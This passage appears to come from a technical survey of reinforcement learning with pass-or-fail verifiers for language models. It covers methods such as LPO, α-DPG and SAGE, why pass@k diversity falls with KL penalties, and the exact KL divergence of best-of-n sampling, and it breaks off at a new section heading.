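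Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO) computes the target explicitly and takes several gradient steps toward it. In the forward KL version, the weight on each response is its target probability minus its current probability within the group. This is the same difference as in the three-response example, but it applies only to sampled responses. No weight can exceed 1 in absolute value, the weights sum to zero without a separate baseline, and they shrink as the policy approaches the target. Qu and colleagues report that LPO had higher pass@1 and pass@k during training than policy-gradient methods with the same implicit targets. They tested models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on logic, mathematics, programming and visual geometry. Because the targets matched, the gains should come from how LPO approaches the target, not from a sharper target.

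LPO lacks some of DPG's advantages. It averages log-probabilities over tokens, which prevents extreme ratios for long responses, but the group probabilities then no longer reflect the true probabilities of whole responses. A group with no passing response still provides no learning signal. The main experiments also set $\beta=0$, so each target reweights the latest policy rather than the fixed reference model. If every update were exact over all possible responses, repeated rounds would still preserve the reference model's proportions among passing responses and converge to the filtered model. With finite groups, sampling errors in those proportions can accumulate because each new target starts from a policy that has already drifted. DPG's weights include $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so its updates counteract this drift.

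## Why diversity falls, and what the choice of divergence changes

RLVR often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large $k$, sometimes below the starting model's level. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) drew attention to this. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao et al., 2026) summarises the proposed explanation that RLVR raises the probability of correct solutions that the starting model already produced, but does not generate new ones.

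### What a fall in pass@k means

The exact optimum of the penalised objective multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every prompt, so pass@k would rise at every $k$. If pass@k falls, the pass rate must have fallen on some prompts, and small drops on hard prompts are enough. When a prompt's pass rate drops from 0.01 to 0.001, its pass@1 falls by less than a percentage point, but its pass@256 falls from 0.92 to 0.23. Raising another prompt's pass rate from 0.5 to 1 adds 50 points to its pass@1 and hardly changes its pass@256.

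Less variety doesn't necessarily lower pass@k, since a model that writes the same correct proof 256 times has a pass@256 of 1. When it does, the reason is probably that one network handles thousands of prompts. If training leaves the network with one dominant approach, its pass rate goes toward 1 on prompts where that approach works and toward 0 on prompts where it fails.

How much diversity falls varies between experiments. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. Their GRPO model scored well above the starting model at pass@1, but below it by pass@16. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, found smaller changes on competition mathematics. Averaged over three benchmarks, GRPO with the KL penalty raised pass@256 by 0.6 percentage points, and GRPO without it lowered pass@256 by 0.7 points. The benchmarks have 40 to 134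 problems each, so these differences amount to one or two problems. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Zhu and colleagues in which giving more weight to failing samples improved accuracy without the loss of coverage. Some common recipes therefore do reduce diversity, but training with a verifier doesn't inevitably reduce it.

It is less clear what the fall implies about a model's abilities. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that RLVR reweights behaviour that the starting model already has and does not create fundamentally new capabilities. But pass@256 can't reliably distinguish a problem that a model is unable to solve from one that it solves once in 10,000 attempts, because all 256 attempts at the second would also fail 97% of the time. Guessing is a further problem when the verifier checks only a final answer. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers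 from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A starting model that guesses widely could therefore look more capable at large $k$ than it is. Lucky guesses almost never produce a valid Lean proof, so the Lean result is the stronger evidence.

Lee and colleagues also cite a theorem by Wu and colleagues that RLVR adds no new responses to the set of passing responses whose probability exceeds some small threshold. The theorem depends on limited sampling, since a passing response that never turns up in a batch gets no direct reinforcement. It can't hold in general at the exact optimum. If the reference pass rate is 0.001 and $\beta$ is small, every passing response becomes almost 1,000 times as probable there, and one that began at $10^{-6}$ ends near $10^{-3}$.

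### When the network cannot represent the target

Dymetman attributes the loss of diversity to misspecification, meaning that no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the target distribution. The experiments on controlled text generation suggested that the filtered model is hard to represent, but a model that always writes the same passing response is easy, because the network only has to favour one token at each position.

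A small $\beta$ favours the easy policy, because differences in pass rate then outweigh differences in KL divergence. If the filtered model is unattainable, the policy with the highest attainable pass rate scores best once $\beta$ is small enough, however few responses it uses. Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee, because it assumes that concentrated policies have the highest pass rates.

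Dymetman's experiment is small enough to compute exactly. There are three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, and 27 possible sequences of length three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, and nine do. About 35% of the reference model's samples pass. The policy is a *bigram* model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Given the middle token, the last token can't depend on the first, so the policy can't represent the filtered model. Dymetman started the policy as close to the reference model as a bigram model can get and ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on $J$ for each $\beta$.

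| $1/\beta$ | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 at 97%, 020 at 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

The pass rate rises to almost 1, while the policy's entropy falls from about 3.1 nats near the reference model to 0.04. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0 nats. At large $1/\beta$, the policy's total variation distance from the filtered model is about 0.67, although Dymetman found a bigram policy whose distance is 0.37. The pattern was the same for eight randomly generated reference models.

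Misspecification explains only part of this collapse. A bigram policy that always passes can use each middle token with just one first token, so it can produce at most three of the nine passing sequences. One policy that reaches this limit always starts and ends with 0 and varies the middle token, producing 000, 010 and 020 in the same relative proportions as the reference model. Its KL divergence from the reference model is lower than that of a policy that always writes 000, and both always pass, so it scores higher at every positive $\beta$. The restriction to bigrams therefore accounts for the drop from nine sequences to three, while the drop from three to one occurs because gradient ascent did not reach the best bigram policy.

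Dymetman reports that training at small $\beta$ still collapsed when the policy could see both earlier tokens and so could represent the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse. This suggests that lowering $\beta$ gradually may matter as much as choosing its final value.

Minimising forward KL to the filtered model avoids the collapse, but the best bigram policy by that measure passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model. It keeps all nine passing sequences likely, and a bigram model can't do that without also producing many sequences that fail.

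Real responses are much longer than three tokens, which changes the penalty for collapse. Suppose the reference model gives a 1,000-token response an average log-probability of −0.3 per token. Always writing that response has a KL divergence of 300 nats and scores $1-300\beta$, which is 0.7 at $\beta=0.001$ and −2 at $\beta=0.01$. Even a weak penalty therefore strongly discourages collapse onto one memorised text, but it does much less to prevent collapse onto one method. If a tenth of the reference model's passing responses use some method, using only that method adds just 2.3 nats. At $\beta=0.001$ the added penalty is 0.0023, so a gain in pass rate of a quarter of a percentage point is enough to make giving up all the other methods worthwhile.

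### Divergences between forward and reverse KL

Forward KL to the filtered model accepts many failures, and reverse KL to it is infinite. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of measures between the two, the *α-divergences*. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$D_\alpha(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)=\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big[1-\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi^*(y)^{1-\alpha}\Big].$$

This divergence approaches forward KL as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and reverse KL as $\alpha$ goes to 1. For $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, it is finite even when the policy sometimes fails.

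Their algorithm, α-DPG, is f-DPG with this divergence. Each sampled response gets a *pseudo-reward*, a weight that plays the part of the reward in the policy gradient but depends on the policy:

$$\hat R(y)=\min\!\Big(\Big(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\Big)^{1-\alpha}-1,\;M\Big).$$

The cap $M$, set to 10, stops a few responses with very large ratios from dominating a batch. The cap takes effect at a ratio of 11 when $\alpha=0$ and at 121 when $\alpha=0.5$. The baseline for each response is the average pseudo-reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

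The earlier example with responses A, B and C illustrates the effect of $\alpha$. There, the policy generates A too rarely and B too often, and C fails.

| $\alpha$ | A (ratio 2.67) | B (ratio 0.33) | C (ratio 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | −0.42 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −1 |

At $\alpha=0$, writing B too often gets two thirds as much weight as failing. At $\alpha=0.999$, the two passing responses get almost the same weight, and the update is close to REINFORCE with the verifier's result as the reward.

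Kruszewski and colleagues also prove that the divergence splits into two parts. Let $\mu_\theta$ be the policy's pass rate and $\pi_{\text{pass}}$ the policy conditioned on passing. Then

$$D_\alpha(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)=\frac{1-\mu_\theta^{\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}+\mu_\theta^{\alpha}\,D_\alpha(\pi_{\text{pass}}\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The left-hand term penalises failing responses, and the right-hand term penalises changes to the proportions among passing responses. In the paper's example, a reference model gives three responses probabilities 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, and the middle one fails. A trained policy gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At $\alpha=0.1$ the reference model is closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.45 compared with 0.56 for the trained policy. The trained policy is closer at $\alpha=0.5$, with 0.58 compared with 0.75, and at $\alpha=0.99$, with 10.3 compared with 34.1.

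The formula also connects $\alpha$ to $\beta$. When $\alpha$ and the pass rate are both near 1, the divergence is approximately $\frac{1-\mu_\theta}{1-\alpha}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pass}}\|\pi^*)$. For small $\beta$, the reverse KL to the tilted distribution has almost the same form, with $\beta$ in place of $1-\alpha$. In this range, choosing a divergence is therefore similar to choosing the strength of a KL penalty. For example, $\alpha=0.999$ sets roughly the same trade-off between passing and diversity as $\beta=0.001$.

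### Results on Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to write Lean proofs. They took 10,000 solvable problems from Lean Workbook and kept 200 for testing. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise. Most methods trained for 200 steps, drawing four proofs for each of 128 problems per step. α-DPG used the same four proofs to estimate the reference model's pass rate on each problem. Using 128 stored samples instead gave no clear improvement.

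Their GRPO baseline was the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, with $\beta=0$ or $\beta=0.1$. Other baselines included GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs, training directly on pass@k, and RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. They drew 256 proofs per test problem, so pass@256 is the share of the 200 problems with at least one valid proof. The table gives selected results.

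| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 173 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0$ | 70.0 | 81.0 | 162 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 60.7 | 87.0 | 174 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 | 163 |
| GRPO with bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 172 |
| Training on pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 | 175 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0$ | 61.8 | 88.0 | 176 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.25$ | 62.0 | 88.5 | 177 |
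| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.9$ | 67.0 | 86.0 | 172 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.96$ | 69.6 | 86.0 | 172 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.97$ | 70.3 | 81.5 | 163 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.999$ | 71.7 | 81.5 | 163 |

Raising $\alpha$ trades coverage for precision, as the theory predicts, and it also makes the proofs less varied. One measure of variety is the entropy of the *premises*, the established theorems that a proof cites. This fell from 4.14 nats in the starting model to 2.60 under GRPO without the penalty and 2.54 at $\alpha=0.999$, but only to 3.87 at $\alpha=0.25$. On one closely examined problem, the model trained with GRPO without the penalty wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

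They also sorted the problems by pass rate before and after training. GRPO without the penalty and α-DPG at $\alpha=0.999$ made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but the trained models could no longer solve some hard ones in 256 attempts. With α-DPG at $\alpha=0.25$ or GRPO at $\beta=0.1$, fewer problems became easy and only three became unsolvable.

The experiment supports the KL penalty more than the paper's framing suggests. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL, not to the target. But their main GRPO baseline has no KL penalty, so it doesn't minimise a reverse KL to any tilted distribution. The GRPO run with a penalty, at $\beta=0.1$, solved one more problem than the starting model, and its premise entropy of 3.94 was higher than that of α-DPG at $\alpha=0.25$. Reverse KL at that strength therefore didn't reduce coverage here. The run was less precise,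 with a pass@1 of 60.7% compared with 67.0% for α-DPG at $\alpha=0.9$, but the objectives of these two runs are roughly similar. The gap between them may therefore have more to do with how quickly each method learns in 200 steps than with the optimum it approaches.

The claim that α-DPG has the best coverage rests on a difference of a few problems. At $\alpha=0.25$ it solved two more than training on pass@k and three more than GRPO at $\beta=0.1$. A small change in $\alpha$ can make a larger difference than that, since raising it from 0.96 to 0.97 lost nine problems and raising it again to 0.98 regained four. The comparison also includes 13 values of $\alpha$ but only two of $\beta$ for otherwise identical GRPO runs. A full sweep of $\beta$ might produce a similar curve, and it would be the most informative experiment to add.

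Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one starting model, and that α-DPG is unstable without the cap when $\alpha$ is 0.5 or less. They also leave open whether the divergence matters because it changes the best policy the network can represent or because it changes the path of training. They suggest testing this by raising $\alpha$ gradually during a run. If the final model keeps more diversity than one trained at high $\alpha$ throughout, the path of training matters.

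### Placing the blame on the target

Lee and colleagues attribute low diversity to the reference model. The tilted distribution keeps the reference model's proportions among passing responses, so a policy could match the distribution perfectly and still seldom produce a valid line of reasoning that is rare under the reference model.

The title of GX-Chen and colleagues (2025), *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, suggests that they also attribute the loss of diversity to the objective. According to Lee and colleagues, the paper finds that RL with a KL penalty can be suboptimal both for exploiting known solutions and for exploring new ones, and proposes reshaping the reward as a partial remedy. Reshaping the reward changes the target, which is the tilted distribution, but leaves the direction of the KL divergence unchanged.

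A short calculation shows why the direction of the penalty can't fix a skewed reference model. Suppose the objective subtracts $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, the forward KL from the reference model, in place of the usual reverse KL. Setting the derivative for each response to the same constant $c$ gives the optimum

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c-r(y)},$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. All passing responses have the same reward, so they again keep the reference model's proportions. Only the pass rate changes. For $p=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$ the best policy passes 91% of the time, whereas under the reverse KL penalty it passes 99.96% of the time. The forward penalty makes it costly to abandon anything the reference model writes, including its failures. Forward KL to the *filtered* model has no such cost, since the filtered model gives failures zero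 probability. Papers that recommend or reject "forward KL" may mean either.

Lee and colleagues change the distribution that the penalty pulls the policy toward, in order to make rare solutions more likely. Their method, SAGE, multiplies the reference model by a positive *guide function* $g(y)$, so the optimum becomes proportional to $g(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The guide is a product of one factor $g_t$ per token, so this is equivalent to adding a bonus of $\beta\sum_t\log g_t$ to the reward. They prove that a suitable guide can raise any rare passing response above a chosen probability. However, to raise a response from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, the guide must favour it 1,000 times as strongly as the average response, and nobody knows in advance which rare responses will pass.

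Their best practical guide, called Branch, uses the policy's uncertainty:

$$g_t=1+\gamma\,\max(H_t-\tau,\,0),$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution and $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are constants. The idea is that high entropy often marks a point where several lines of reasoning are open. But $g_t$ is the same for every token that the policy might choose there. The bonus therefore favours responses that pass through many uncertain points, whether or not the policy takes the less common route at any of them.

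They tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five random seeds. The table gives averages over AIME, AMC23 and the hardest problems in MATH-500, which are all math problems with checkable final answers.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.227 | 0.708 |
| GRPO with reverse KL penalty | 0.266 | 0.714 |
| GRPO without penalty | 0.258 | 0.701 |
| GRPO with forward KL penalty | 0.265 | 0.727 |
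| GRPO with Branch guide | 0.284 | 0.729 |

Removing the penalty raised rewards in training but lowered scores on both test measures, which Lee and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the reward. Branch had the best averages, but on AIME the standard deviation of pass@1 across seeds was about 0.03, larger than most of the differences between methods. The forward KL penalty did almost as well as Branch at pass@256 and no worse than the reverse KL penalty at pass@1, so these results don't show much harm from its tolerance of failures. Branch didn't fully prevent the loss of coverage in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where pass@64 was 0.778 before training, 0.771 after GRPO and 0.774 after Branch.

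A count of solution methods on AIME gives more direct evidence on rare reasoning. Proof by contradiction appeared in 0.7% of the starting model's correct solutions, 0.8% of GRPO's and 3.3% of those from GRPO with Branch. The count relies on keywords, so it may partly reflect wording, but Branch was meant to produce this kind of change.

A skewed reference model explains why rare solutions stay rare after training, but it can't explain why pass@k falls below the starting model's. Even a skewed target makes every passing response more likely than it was before training. The fall has to come from a failure to reach that target, because of the network's limits or the way training proceeds, and a new reference distribution helps with that only indirectly.

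### When lost coverage matters

Coverage matters most when the verifier is still available at the time of use. A proof search can generate hundreds of candidates, run the verifier on each and keep the first that passes, so a mathematician who draws 256 Lean proofs per problem cares about pass@256 and hardly at all about pass@1. In the Lean experiment, the starting model would solve more problems for this mathematician than the model trained by GRPO without the penalty (173 versus 162). With fewer than 16 attempts per problem, the trained model would be the better choice on average. Anyone who still has the starting model could also try the trained model first and use the starting model for the remaining attempts, which recovers much of the lost coverage but requires running two models.

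A person who reads one answer per question benefits from the gain in pass@1 and rarely notices the loss at large $k$. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) agrees that collapse onto one answer is generally harmless on benchmarks with a single correct answer, but argues that it does harm when several answers are valid or the available information doesn't settle the question. A doctor who sees abdominal pain and fever wants to hear about both appendicitis and a kidney stone, and no program can check at that moment which diagnosis is right.

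Their solution is to train the model to write several distinct answers in one response and to reward it for the number of correct ones. Repeating an answer earns nothing extra, so variety raises the reward directly, and the method doesn't have to rely on variety already in the reference model. They compared this with drawing three separate samples from a model trained by ordinary RLVR, using Qwen3-8B for both. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the number of correct programs per set of three rose from 0.98 to 1.35, and the accuracy of a single selected program rose from 0.29 to 0.49. On DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset, the score for correct diagnoses per set rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but the accuracy of the first diagnosis was 0.42, compared with 0.50 for a single sample from the ordinary model.

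## Best-of-n sampling with a pass-or-fail check

Best-of-n sampling moves a model's output away from the reference model without changing any weights. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. With a pass-or-fail verifier, it returns a response that passed, or one of the failures if none did. The returned response is random, so the procedure defines a policy, $\pi^{(n)}$, whose pass@1 equals the reference model's pass@n.

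### The usual formula and its assumption

Papers that compare best-of-n with RL often take its KL divergence from the reference model to be

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula depends on neither the prompt nor the reward. To derive it, replace each response's reward with its quantile $u$, the fraction of the reference model's responses that score lower. If no two samples ever tie, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the largest of $n$ such values has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is then

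$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Samples can tie because different responses earn the same reward or because the same response comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025) that the formula is only an upper bound even when every response has a different reward. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ grows. The formula is accurate when repeats are rare. If no response has probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$.

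*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the upper bound to cases where many responses share the same reward, as they do with a verifier. It also shows that the formula is exact if each response has its own reward and the rewards vary continuously.

Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimator, which uses the reference model's probability $\varepsilon$ of the returned response:

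$$d_n(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\frac{n-1}{n}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

Averaging the estimator over returned responses gives an estimate of the KL divergence. In a test with Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers hold most of the probability, the usual formula was already far too high at $n\approx 20$, and the estimator was much closer to a tighter bound. The estimator's average is conjectured never to fall below the true divergence, but the evidence for this is only numerical.

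The estimator $d_n(\varepsilon)$ is of little use with a verifier because it corrects for repeated responses, while most ties under a verifier are between different responses that get the same verdict. For a proof of several hundred tokens, $\varepsilon$ is negligible, so $d_n(\varepsilon)$ almost equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

### The exact value for a 0/1 reward

With a verifier there is no need for an estimator of this kind, because the divergence depends only on $n$ and the reference pass rate $p$. Let $q=1-p$. All $n$ samples fail with probability $q^n$, so best-of-n passes with probability $1-q^n$. If any sample passes, the returned response is a draw from the filtered model, provided that the choice among passing samples ignores their content. (Returning the shortest one, for example, would break this.) If none passes, it is a draw from the reference model's failures. Hence

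$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\dfrac{1-q^n}{p} & \text{if } y \text{ passes,}\\[2mm] \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q^{n-1} & \text{if } y \text{ fails.}\end{cases}$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of these two factors:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=(1-q^n)\log\frac{1-q^n}{p}+(n-1)\,q^n\log q .$$

As $n$ grows, both $q^n$ and $nq^n$ go to zero, and the divergence approaches $-\log p$, the same upper limit as for the penalised objective. The table shows the values for $p=0.1$. Its last column gives the value of $\beta$, derived in the next subsection, for which the penalised objective has the same optimum.

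| $n$ | Pass rate | Exact KL (nats) | Usual formula (nats) | Equivalent $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.815 | 1.42 | 1.84 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 2.29 | 3.17 | 0.11 |
| 256 | above 0.9999 | 2.30 | 4.55 | 0.03 |

The formula is also far too high on hard prompts. For $p=0.001$ and $n=16$, the exact value is 0.03 nats, because more than 98% of batches contain no pass, and best-of-16 then returns an ordinary failure. The exact value at $n=16$ peaks at about 1.50 nats, near $p=0.15$, so the formula is at least 0.33 nats too high on every prompt.

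Beirami and colleagues note that published curves of reward against KL based on the formula understate how well best-of-n does. With a verifier, the error can reverse a comparison. Suppose an RL policy always passes on a prompt with $p=0.1$ and has a measured divergence of 3 nats. According to the formula, best-of-256 reaches the same pass rate at 4.55 nats, so RL appears to diverge less from the reference model. The actual divergence of best-of-256 is only 2.30 nats.

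Computing the exact value requires an estimate of $p$. For the ceiling, $-\log p$, Beirami and colleagues provide the unbiased estimator $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{M-1}$, where $M$ is the number of responses sampled up to and including the first pass. The estimate is 0 if the first response passes and 2.83 if the first pass comes on the tenth attempt.

### Best-of-n as a tilted distribution

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of every passing response by one factor and that of every failing response by another. The tilted distribution has the same form, so with a 0/1 reward the two are identical for the right $\beta$. Dividing the passing factor by the failing one gives

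$$e^{1/\beta}=\frac{1-q^n}{p\,q^{n-1}}=1+\frac1q+\frac1{q^2}+\dots+\frac1{q^{n-1}} .$$

For $p=0.1$ and $n=16$, passing responses become 8.15 times as probable and failing ones 0.206 times as probable. The ratio of these two factors is 39.6, so $\beta=1/\log 39.6$, or about 0.27. In the toy case with five responses, best-of-2 gives them probabilities 0.15, 0.33, 0.27, 0.125 and 0.125, which is the tilted distribution for $\beta=0.91$.

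On each prompt, no policy with the same KL divergence from the reference model passes more often than best-of-n. Best-of-n also samples exactly from the distribution that penalised RL can only approach by gradient steps. It works even under misspecification, because the verifier does the filtering that the network may be unable to learn. In Dymetman's example with 27 sequences, best-of-16 would pass 99.9% of the time and keep all nine passing sequences in their original proportions, which no bigram policy can do.

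Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate $\mu$ instead of $\beta$, which is easy to do here. The required number of samples is $n=\log(1-\mu)/\log(1-p)$, rounded up. A pass rate of 0.9 requires 22 samples if $p=0.1$, 4 if $p=0.5$ and about 2,300 if $p=0.001$. For $p=0.1$, choosing randomly between 21 and 22 samples, with suitable probabilities, would give a pass rate of exactly 0.9, and the result would still be a tilted distribution.

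### One n, a different β on every prompt

The formula for $\beta$ contains the reference pass rate, so a fixed $n$ corresponds to a different penalty on each prompt. For $n=16$:

| Reference pass rate $p$ | Pass rate of best-of-16 | Exact KL (nats) | Equivalent $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | above 0.9999 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | above 0.9999 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.815 | 1.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.149 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
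| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

The ratio $e^{1/\beta}$ is at least $n$, so $\beta$ is at most $1/\log n$, which is 0.36 for $n=16$. On easy prompts, $\beta$ falls towards zero. The pass@k objective of Matrenok and colleagues does the opposite, applying the strongest penalty to the easiest prompts. The two patterns are consistent because pass@k is the pass rate of best-of-k applied to the trained policy. Training for pass@k can neglect easy prompts because repeated sampling will solve them anyway.

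Because $\beta$ varies between prompts, best-of-n is not optimal over a whole set of them. For example, on two prompts with $p=0.5$ and $p=0.01$, best-of-16 passes 57.4% of the time on average, with an average divergence of 0.48 nats. The optimum for a single $\beta$ of 0.31 has the same average divergence and passes 58.2% of the time, so the loss from using a fixed $n$ is small here. The optimum passes slightly less often on the easy prompt (96%) and more often on the hard one (20%, compared with 15%).

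### Rewards with more than two values

When the reward has more than two values, best-of-n and the tilted distribution usually differ. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) places both in one family of policies that reweight each response according to its quantile $u$. Best-of-n uses the weight $nu^{n-1}$. If the quantile itself is the reward, the penalised optimum uses a weight proportional to $e^{cu}$, where $c$ is a constant. These two functions have different shapes. With a 0/1 reward, however, only the ratio between the weights of passing and failing responses matters, and some value of $c$ always reproduces the best-of-n ratio.

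Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, while the tilted distribution also depends on the gaps between them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outcomes, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 makes the middle outcome 2.5 times as probable and the top one 3.7 times as probable, although the top reward is five times the middle one. In this example, the expected reward of best-of-n stays clearly below the highest achievable at the same KL divergence until $n$ is around 50.

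The paper's alternative, soft best-of-n, picks one of the $n$ samples with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Its distribution converges to $\pi_\beta$ as $n$ grows, and for rewards between 0 and 1 the forward KL is at most $\sinh^2(\frac{1}{2\beta})/n$. At $\beta=0.1$, this bound falls to 0.1 nats at about 55,000 samples.

Mroueh bounds the gap between ordinary best-of-n and RL with a KL budget $\Delta$. He sets $n=e^\Delta$ and assumes that rewards lie between $-M$ and $M$. If $\beta_\Delta$ is the coefficient whose optimum uses exactly the budget, and $\pi_\Delta$ is that optimum, then

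$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_\Delta)\le\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,M\,(e^{2M/\beta_\Delta}-1)}{\beta_\Delta}\,e^{-\Delta/2}.$$

The last factor shrinks as the budget grows, but $\beta_\Delta$ shrinks too, which raises the bound. With a verifier, $p=0.1$ and $n=4$, the bound is about 83 nats, while the true divergence is 0.51. Most of that gap comes from setting $n=e^\Delta$. Best-of-4 uses only 0.22 nats of the 1.39-nat budget, and matching the RL policy would take between 15 and 16 samples. The bound doesn't apply for $n$ above $1/p$, because no optimum uses a budget larger than $-\log p$.

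Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, compare best-of-n with the RL optimum for long outputs. Earlier work by Yang and colleagues treated tokens as independent, but here each token can depend on a fixed number of preceding ones, and the reward is assumed to be a sum of local scores along the text. If $n$ grows as $e^{m\delta}$, where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ is the KL budget per token, the divergence between best-of-n and the RL optimum, divided by $m$, goes to zero. Even a budget of 0.01 nats per token then requires about 22,000 samples for 1,000 tokens, and the total divergence could still be large. A verifier's verdict is also not normally a sum of local scores, since one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof.

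They also show that, for a single step in which no two samples tie, the two distributions are exactly equal only when the reward is continuous and its cumulative distribution has an exponential shape. A 0/1 reward produces ties, so its exact equivalence doesn't contradict their theorem.

These results do not show how much the difference between best-of-n and the tilted distribution matters for graded rewards, such as the share of unit tests passed. Beirami and colleagues give a three-outcome example in which the two distributions visibly differ, yet their samples beat the reference model's almost equally often at the same KL divergence.

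### Costs and limits at use time

Best-of-n requires drawing $n$ samples for every query, whereas training is done once. Sampling one response at a time and stopping at the first pass reduces the number of samples without changing the output distribution. With a cap of $n$ attempts, the average number of samples is $(1-q^n)/p$, where $p$ is the probability that a sample passes and $q=1-p$. For $p=0.1$ and a cap of 16, the average is 8.1.

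*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) considers verifiers that take a lot of compute to run. It adds a reward model that takes little compute and ranks the candidates, so the verifier checks only the most promising ones. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks, the best numbers of samples and checks varied so much between problems that any fixed choice uses more compute than easy problems need or stops too soon on hard ones.

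The ADAP algorithm draws progressively larger batches, checks the candidates that a reward model ranks highest, and stops at the first pass. In tests limited to problems with at least one correct sampled candidate, it always found a correct one. The most efficient fixed setting with the same success rate used 5.5 times as much compute on LiveCodeBench and 2.9 times as much on HMMT, a mathematics competition. Because the ranking favours passing responses with high reward-model scores, ADAP doesn't return passing responses in the same proportions as the reference model.

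Best-of-n sampling also requires the verifier to be available when the model is in use. Proof checkers are available then, and so are unit tests that a programmer has already written. A program that compares answers with a known solution can't be used on a problem that nobody has solved, and anyone who has the solution gains little from generating it again. Training is the only way to benefit from this kind of verifier.

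Best-of-n rarely produces a pass when $p$ is close to zero. If the reference model passes once in a million attempts, best-of-256 passes 0.03% of the time. The penalised optimum at $\beta=0.1$ passes about 2% of the time, and best-of-n needs about 22,000 samples per query to match it. Training rarely produces a pass on such a prompt either, but a trained network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on easier problems may raise its pass rate on this one. Best-of-n can't benefit in this way because it treats each prompt separately.

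## Fine-tuning on samples that pass the check

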